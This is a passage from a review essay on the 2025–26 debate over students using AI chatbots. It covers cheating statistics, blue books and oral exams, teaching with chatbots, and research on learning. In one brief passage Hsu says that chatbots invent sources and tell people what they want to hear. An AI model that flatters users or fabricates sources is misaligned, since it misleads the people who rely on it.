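The bigger difficulty is that these surveys count how many students have ever cheated, not how often they cheat. A student who copied one homework answer in 2015 counts the same as one who has Claude write every paper. When well over half of students have already cheated, that share can't grow much, even if each of them cheats ten times as often. Walsh never denied that students cheated before. Newser's *ChatGPT Already Has Upended College* (2025) highlights a remark by one of the students he interviewed,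 who said that "the ceiling has been blown off." That claim is about how much each student cheats, so figures for how many have ever cheated neither support nor refute it.

Austin Sarat, who teaches law and politics at Amherst College, traces the problem to high school. In *College cheating crisis started long before AI chatbots*, a 2026 article for The Conversation, he recalls asking students who had just finished their first year how many had cheated in high school. Most raised their hands, without apparent shame. He cites a 2020 finding that 64 percent of 70,000 high school students had cheated on a test and 58 percent had plagiarized. A 2020 study of 840 undergraduates found that 32 percent had cheated in some way on an exam. The undergraduate figure is a useful baseline for exams, but it doesn't cover take-home essays, which Walsh and Hsu were writing about.

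Fortune republished the article that June as *47% of Harvard seniors admit to cheating* (2026), and the headline added that the problem existed long before ChatGPT. The Harvard figure is weak evidence for this because it comes from a 2024 survey of 850 seniors, who had been able to use ChatGPT for more than a year. Sarat's figure from Ohio State University is better evidence because it predates ChatGPT. Reported misconduct cases there rose by 57 percent between 2014 and 2018.

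Sarat, who names neither Walsh nor Hsu, calls for colleges to treat cheating as a bad habit and work against it for all four years, with severe consequences for students they catch. He also reports that Princeton recently gave up a 133-year-old ban on supervising exams, partly because of AI. If he is right, people raised the alarm late and blamed chatbots for too much of the problem.

Scanlon (2026), in *A generation of cheaters*, agrees that cheating is old but argues that how much students cheat depends partly on the tools available. In the 1940s, 20 percent of college students reported having cheated in high school, and by the time the internet arrived the figure was over 70 percent. These figures give the argument little support, because the internet can't have caused a rise that happened before it arrived. They do show that the total amount of cheating can change, and not just the methods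 students use.

Looking to history can also make people complacent. Education Next's *Of AI and Our Desire to Believe the Kids are Alright* accuses the Columbia linguist John McWhorter of "a kind of seductive tech surrender" for shrugging off worries about AI, phones and social media in his *Atlantic* essay "My Students Use AI. So What?"

### Is cheating the wrong thing to worry about?

Bellwether's *The Leading Indicator*, a newsletter on AI in education, uses the phrase "moral panic" more for the reaction to Walsh's article than for the article itself. Bellwether argues that AI is exposing problems that already existed. If a chatbot can produce a passable five-paragraph essay in seconds, perhaps teachers were assigning work that didn't test the right skills, and students who use it are behaving rationally in a system that rewards finishing work over understanding it. But Bellwether is alarmed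 too, and says the job market for new graduates "should terrify" educators more than any statistics on cheating.

Two articles in The Conversation, neither about Walsh or Hsu in particular, also try to shift attention away from cheating. *Student cheating dominates talk of generative AI in higher ed* (2025), by a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross, argues that the focus on cheating hides other ethical questions, including student privacy and the use of copyrighted material to build AI models. *The greatest risk of AI in higher education isn't cheating* (2026) says that the greatest risk is the erosion of learning itself. Hsu would agree, but the two risks are hard to separate when a student gets Claude to write a paper, which both breaks the rules and skips the lesson. The distinction matters more for uses that a professor allows, such as summarizing a reading, where a student can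 skip the learning without cheating.

Claire Potter develops this line of criticism furthest. Her essay came out in her newsletter on July 22, 2025, three weeks after Hsu's, and later in Public Seminar. She doesn't think cheating is rare, and she quotes one student who says that students are "cheating en masse" before turning to Hsu's description of them as resourceful. She criticizes faculty for "recirculating old narratives about cheating" when they should be trying to understand why AI attracts students.

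Colleges say they assign writing because writing is thinking, but Potter considers this only partially true. Most courses are now steps toward a major or a requirement, and students know the paper is assigned to be graded. Professors set a page length and a citation style, then mark the paper against a rubric. Potter argues that they are reading it as a product. If they didn't think of writing that way, she writes, "we wouldn't believe that there was a fake version of the product." She builds on Meghan O'Rourke, the editor of *The Yale Review*, who wrote that higher education can appear to prize product over process and that students can now use AI to get "the technocrat's A."

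That last step goes too far. A running coach who asks for a log of each morning's run cares about the running, but a runner can still fake the log. In the same way, a paper can be false evidence of thinking even if the professor cares only about the thinking. Potter's argument works better as an explanation of why students don't feel very guilty. They have spent years handing in work that teachers checked against a list.

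Read that way, Potter mostly agrees with Hsu, who also traces the problem to schooling that taught students to chase grades. They disagree about what colleges would lose. Potter points out that most students will never be writers like her, and asks why professors treat writing as anything but a tool when students may be more creative with images, fashion or science. She wonders whether it could be a good thing if AI wrecked the humanities as we know them. Hsu thinks that writing shapes everyone's thinking, including an accountant's. Potter never really answers this point, and she can't dismiss it, because she grants that writing is partly thinking.

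Hsu's reply to Lehrer has something in common with these critics' views. He told WNYC that the panic was "to some degree, justified," because AI was interrupting a process that belongs to college, though he didn't believe that students were thinking less than before. Later in the program he granted that, to some degree, it was all just a moral panic. He probably meant that people were right to be alarmed but directed too much of their alarm at students. He said the larger moral panic, "if there should be one," ought to be about the use of AI in general. People over 40 or 50 might be horrified by students' shortcuts, he said, but many institutions were pushing products that didn't seem as good as their makers claimed. He called reorganizing society around reliance on these tools "quite dangerous" and a far bigger problem than anything at school.

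This makes it hard to accuse Hsu of exaggerating how much students cheat, which a survey can measure by counting those who paste in AI text. His larger claim, about society, is much harder to check. On the air, his evidence for it was mainly that chatbots make mistakes, invent sources and tell people what they want to hear. More accurate chatbots would remove some of those objections and probably make people rely on them more.

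## Should colleges keep AI out of student writing or teach with it?

Teachers had to plan assignments for autumn 2025 whether or not anyone knew how many students were cheating. Some wanted students to write where a teacher could watch them, others wanted to use chatbots in class, and a few wanted to avoid the technology entirely. Many combined these approaches.

### Supervised writing and oral exams

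Clay Shirky became known for his enthusiastic books about the internet and is now a vice provost at New York University, where he helps teachers and students adapt to digital tools. In *Students Hate Them. Universities Need Them*, a New York Times op-ed of August 26, Shirky (2025) described realizing that his approach to AI wasn't working. His office had suggested talking with students about how AI could interfere with their learning. A philosophy professor at the university's Abu Dhabi campus had tried this and told him it had failed.

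Ma (2025) reports in *Colleges should go 'medieval' on students to beat AI cheating* that Shirky had encouraged "engaged" uses of AI, such as exploring ideas and getting feedback. But students kept using it to write papers and skip the reading. Shirky reasoned that since most of the mental effort in writing is now optional, colleges must find new ways to require it. He proposed in-class essays in blue books, oral exams, required office hours and other work that students do in real time.

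Shirky calls these the "medieval options," because European universities once taught mainly by speech, and written assignments reached American schools only in the late 19th century. He denies that going back would mean a "loss of rigor," in a passage quoted in Academica's *Higher ed can draw on an older, more relational model*. This history shows that colleges can manage without student papers, but not that students learn as much without them. Shirky also concedes that oral exams are hard to run in classes of hundreds, and that timed tests may favor quick thinkers over deep ones.

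Krause (2025), in *Enough With the Blue-books Already!*, replied within two weeks. He remembers the blue book solution as a joke from 2022, when he would usually ask why students shouldn't use a stone and chisel. His most practical objection is that about a quarter of college students take all their classes online. He also argues that nobody writes especially well against the clock, without feedback or a chance to revise, and that a short-answer exam would be a better test. He calls the idea lazy because it spares teachers the work of redesigning their assignments.

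The last charge seems unfair, because Shirky says he has tried redesigning assignments, and oral exams are a lot of work. Krause himself checks the history of a student's Google Doc, talks to anyone he suspects and lets them redo the assignment. Every student he has confronted has confessed, but he can't tell from that whether students he never suspected also used AI. He is more persuasive when he points out that small writing classes already include much of what Shirky wants, such as office hours and discussion. He suggests that colleges revive small classes of no more than 25 students, though he admits they couldn't do it everywhere.

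Elizabeth Wardle, who directs the writing center at Miami University in Ohio, also thinks class size is a large part of the problem. Her Dayton Daily News op-ed, *Writing has changed*, argues that public universities are raising class sizes and teaching loads as legislators cut funding, which leaves too few teachers to assign blue book essays widely. She adds that students who write by hand, with no chance to plan, research or revise, learn less from writing and get no practice with current tools. She wants states to stop funding colleges as "diploma factories," which may be right but doesn't help a teacher who has 200 students this term.

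Critics quoted in Axios' *Blue books make an "out of step" campus comeback in the AI era* (2026) say that timed handwriting puts multilingual writers and students who need disability accommodations at a massive disadvantage. Typing in class would help some of these students, but it wouldn't give them more time. The Associated Press report *ChatGPT bans evolve into ‘AI literacy’ as colleges scramble* (Gecker, 2025) describes how Emily DeJeu, who teaches communication at Carnegie Mellon's business school, has replaced written homework with in-class laptop quizzes, using a browser that students can't leave.

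One of the best objections to Shirky came from a student. The Point's *Edu Ex Machina*, which appeared within two weeks of his op-ed, describes a semester of courses that professors had redesigned to keep AI out. A history course known for its writing instruction dropped the option of a final paper, and a religion course shortened its assignments. The student acknowledges the problem and says many classmates use AI for all their preliminary thinking. But the student's own arguments were getting shallower because no course required a thought that took longer than a couple of hours. The in-class essays began to resemble AI output, "vaguely appropriate regurgitations" of the assigned texts.

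This is only one person's impression, but it points to a drawback that Shirky's proposals don't address. An oral exam can show whether a student understands a book, but it gives no practice in working on an argument for a month. Sarofian-Butin (2025), in *Return of handwritten essays is a hopeless response to ChatGPT*, compared professors who bring back blue books to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see better there.

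Not all of Shirky's critics think better assignments will solve the problem. In *Blue books are a bad idea*, Gans agrees that modifying assignments is an arms race, because when teachers ask students to critique AI output, students can have AI write the critique.

### Teaching with chatbots

During the 2024–25 academic year, Piers Gelly, who teaches English at the University of Virginia, asked 72 students in four sections of his writing course to decide whether AI could replace him. He describes the experiment in a Literary Hub essay, *What Happened When I Tried to Replace Myself with ChatGPT in My English Classroom*. In an anonymous survey at the start, 56 percent said they had used AI to brainstorm for graded writing, 50 percent to proofread and 28 percent to outline. When he asked whether using AI in an English class was unethical, the most common answer was "neutral." Gelly concluded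 that the students were confused rather than cynical.

The students then did a series of assignments with and without AI. They generally found its prose bland, but many liked the topics it suggested for their midterm essays on technology. Gelly had several of them read their AI-generated titles aloud. Of the eight he prints, four begin with "Navigating" and the other four include "connection." The students had felt some personal stake in these topics, and it bothered them to hear how similar they were.

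In another exercise, students read out two introductions to their midterms, one written by AI, and the class guessed which one the student had written. A student named Max read a lively account of a midnight snowball fight, a bloody nose and a girl with kind eyes. Gelly and the class voted unanimously that Max had written it, but ChatGPT had. Until then, Gelly had thought he could reliably spot AI prose.

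Students also got feedback on their midterms from both Gelly and a chatbot. Most preferred his, though even his strongest supporters said that the chatbot often gave similar advice faster. At the end of the semester, 68 of the 72 students voted that they still needed a course like his and an instructor like him. One of the four who disagreed, Drew, sounds a lot like Alex in Hsu's essay. He wrote that three credits cost him more than $5,000 and that he would rather have studied something like real estate finance.

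Gelly is cautious about the vote. He suspects some students wanted to spare his feelings, and three used AI to write final essays defending human writing. The vote also measured what students thought of the course, not whether their writing improved. Still, the course seems to have changed how some students saw their habits. Cam, who had used ChatGPT on almost every assignment, discovered she had forgotten how to edit her own work. She might not have admitted this to a professor who simply banned AI. Gelly could also give students a lot of attention because his sections averaged 18 people.

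A University of Southern California study suggests that this kind of active guidance from professors can move students from shortcuts to more thoughtful uses of AI (Medzerian, 2025, *AI is changing how students learn — or avoid learning*). Encouragement alone may not be enough. Reagle (2026) wrote in an October blog post about his own teaching that urging students to use AI for learning had had little effect. A couple of them kept handing in AI-generated work even after he took off points and warned that he would run their papers through an AI detector.

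Others think teachers should worry more about honesty than about the tool. A post on the economics site Econlib, which starts from Walsh's article, argues that the problem arises when students present AI's work as their own. The writer openly uses AI and revised the post with Gemini and Grammarly. The writer compares students who have AI write their papers to someone who wears the mechanical loader suit from the film *Aliens* to the gym, an analogy similar to Ted Chiang's forklift.

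That comparison works against the argument about honesty. Someone who wears the suit openly isn't lying to anyone but isn't getting stronger either. In the same way, a student could disclose every use of AI and still learn nothing.

Honest students may also find it hard to say where their own work ends. Potter quotes Meghan O'Rourke's description of a student who asks a chatbot for a summary and then an outline, after which the chatbot offers to draft the opening paragraphs. Shirky told Washington Square News (2025), NYU's student newspaper, that students were only moderately willing to disclose their AI use to professors. He said the main thing he had learned from their feedback was that "students don't trust us."

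### Refusing AI

The literary magazine n+1 responded to Hsu by name in *Large Language Muddle* (2025), an essay by its editors from September 10 that Truthdig republished. *Large Language Muddle* groups his article with others under the label "the AI-and-I essay." It says the writer of such an essay begins in dismay, tries a chatbot, is impressed, and falls back on praising human imperfection. It quotes Hsu's line about risk, doubt and failure, and asks, "Are our worst qualities the best we can do?" Hsu had also asked what would follow if we took seriously the idea that AI can speed up learning, and the essay replies, "But what if we don't?"

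The editors say Hsu sees the war between human and artificial intelligence as "all but lost," which fits his online headline better than his essay. They have a stronger case against his resigned ending, arguing that such resignation helps the industry sell its products as inevitable. They want publications to reject AI writing and people to feel ashamed of using AI.

They are less militant about colleges. They oppose punishing students and recommend blue books, in-class writing and one-on-one tutoring. They also imagine a first-year course on telling artificial prose from real prose, and Gelly had already taught something similar. They fear a divided system in which privileged students get small seminars while everyone else learns from chatbots, supervised by overworked instructors. Like Krause and Wardle, they say the better methods need more time and support than most teachers have.

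The editors' plan depends on readers who can recognize AI prose, and Gelly's whole class failed to recognize it in the snowball story. The editors admitted that recognizing it would get harder until the models stopped improving. They expected that to happen, but the models have improved enormously since then.

*Why Even Basic A.I. Use Is So Bad for Students* (Berg, 2025), a New York Times op-ed of October 29, made a more philosophical case for keeping AI out. Anastasia Berg, a philosophy professor, found that over half the students in a large lecture course had used AI on their take-home finals against her explicit policy. Some of the recent philosophy she had assigned had the same titles as unrelated ideas in medieval theology, and the students turned in answers about the theology.

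Berg thinks seemingly innocent uses of AI, such as summaries and outlines, do the most harm to developing minds. She reasons that people think in language, so a student who stops working out what a text argues is losing part of the ability to think, not just an academic skill. She warns that such students may become unable to follow a news report or a medical consent form. This is a stronger version of Hsu's claim that writing shapes thinking, and it needs more evidence than one lecture course can provide.

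A reader who commented on a copy of the op-ed objected that Berg treats AI as all or nothing, when students can use it at some times and not at others. The experience of Lily Brown, a college sophomore in Gecker's report, shows why this is hard to settle. The reading for her philosophy class "felt like a different language" until she read AI summaries. The summaries may have helped her read texts she would otherwise have given up on, or they may have kept her from learning to read them on her own. A teacher could find out by having her read the next text without a summary.

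Berg wants colleges to create technology-free spaces and reward students for spending time in them. She says this takes will but no new resources. That may be true of a reading room, but not of oral exams.

### Where the argument stood at the end of 2025

Many colleges and schools banned AI soon after ChatGPT appeared. By September 2025, according to Gecker, they were talking about AI literacy, which means knowing how the tools work, where they fail and when to use them. The University of California, Berkeley, told its faculty to state their rules on AI in every syllabus and offered sample wording for courses that require AI, ban it or allow some of it. Carnegie Mellon told instructors that a blanket ban "is not a viable policy" unless they also change how they teach and assess students.

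Teachers can supervise students' writing and also teach them to use AI. Casey Cuny, a California high school teacher, has his students do most of their writing in class, where he can monitor and lock their screens. He also teaches them to use AI as a study aid.

In November, the 15 scholars and administrators in *How AI Is Changing Higher Education*, a Chronicle of Higher Education forum (Mounk, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), still disagreed about whether to keep AI out of student writing or teach with it. Emily Bender called chatbots "antithetical to learning" and attributed the talk of essential AI skills to companies desperate to recoup their investments. Yascha Mounk wanted students to think both with AI and without it. Jane Rosenzweig described a first-year seminar in which students read and write about AI, but not with it.

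Arvind Narayanan suggested separating essential skills from incidental ones. He noted that children still learn arithmetic, but college calculus students can use calculators. Most people in this dispute could accept that principle but would apply it differently. Berg considers summarizing essential, while many teachers would let a chatbot do it.

Shirky, Krause, Gelly and Berg agreed more than their headlines suggest. All four wanted students to do their own thinking, and none believed that a syllabus rule was enough to ensure it. They disagreed about whether timed writing could replace longer papers, and about how much AI help a student could accept and still learn.

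*The Paradox of AI Assistance*, published in EDUCAUSE Review in December 2025, raised the possibility of age limits on some AI applications so that young people could learn to think critically first. If such limits worked, students would arrive at college having already learned to write without a chatbot.

### The dispute in 2026

In *I, chatbot*, an article for the January/February 2026 Yale Alumni Magazine, Shirky did not repeat his call for blue books. He argued that a history class exists to produce historians, and that papers are a way to get students to make an effort. He also doubted that any adaptation would last while the tools were changing so quickly. He wrote that early research suggests anxious students seeking reassurance are a bigger concern than lazy ones. If so, supervised exams may prevent cheating without doing much about the anxiety behind it.

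David O'Connor, who has taught for 40 years, commented below the article that he now assigns papers only if students can defend them in an oral exam. Oral exams would preserve the long assignments that the student in The Point missed and give a teacher some assurance about who did the thinking. But O'Connor said they quickly become impossible as the number of students grows. Another professor suggested that a brief interview or a few questions in class might be enough.

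Yale Alumni Magazine's *Letters* (2026) shows readers divided over an assignment in which students had ChatGPT write labels for ceramics in the university's art gallery and then criticized the results. Oscar Taube, a pediatrician, planned to adapt the idea for doctors in training. Susanna Schantz thought students would learn more by writing their own labels and comparing them. Both could be right, since doctors will need to check AI's answers at work and students new to ceramics need practice looking at them.

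Many teachers moved writing into the classroom. RealClearBooks' *Classroom Cope* (2026) describes a New York Times article from that spring, based on accounts from nearly 400 high school and college educators. These educators had answered a public call, so they may not be typical.

Students also want changes, though not all the same ones. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon found that students are largely self-taught in AI and strongly want colleges to include it in the curriculum. In *How AI is Impacting College Students Like Me*, a November essay for Time, Kaufman (2026) wrote that AI "tilts the playing field" against students who want to spend college on self-discovery and intellectual exploration. That same week, in *AI doesn’t have to ruin college*, Gibellini (2026) compared telling students not to use AI to telling them not to use Google. A college could address both concerns by supervising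 graded work and letting students use AI to study.

### Does AI help students learn?

Research supports parts of several positions. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon separated uses of AI likely to help learning from uses likely to harm it, and found that students report plenty of both. Students valued AI for answering conceptual questions on the spot and for making practice quizzes and study guides.

The survey gives teachers a reason to distinguish between using a chatbot to explain a reading and using one to write a paper, though it records students' opinions rather than how much they learned. It is much less helpful for deciding whether a chatbot should write an outline, which one teacher might consider an explanation and Berg would consider the work itself. A survey also can't show whether students learn less from blue book essays than from research papers, as Krause believes. Testing that would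 require comparing similar students in courses that use each method, preferably with a later assignment that everyone writes without AI.

Other evidence comes mainly from math. FutureEd reports that carefully designed AI tutors have raised achievement in controlled experiments by asking questions and withholding answers until students reason their way through a problem. But data from ALEKS, an online math program, show students spending less time on each problem, when using AI this way should make them spend more. It is also harder to decide what a writing tutor should withhold, because an essay has no single right answer and a suggested thesis may give away most of the thinking.

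In an MIT study that the n+1 editors cite, people who used ChatGPT to write short, SAT-style essays engaged a narrower range of brain networks and struggled to quote what they had just written. This suggests they were less involved in the writing, but a study of short essays can't show what students would gain or lose over a whole writing course.
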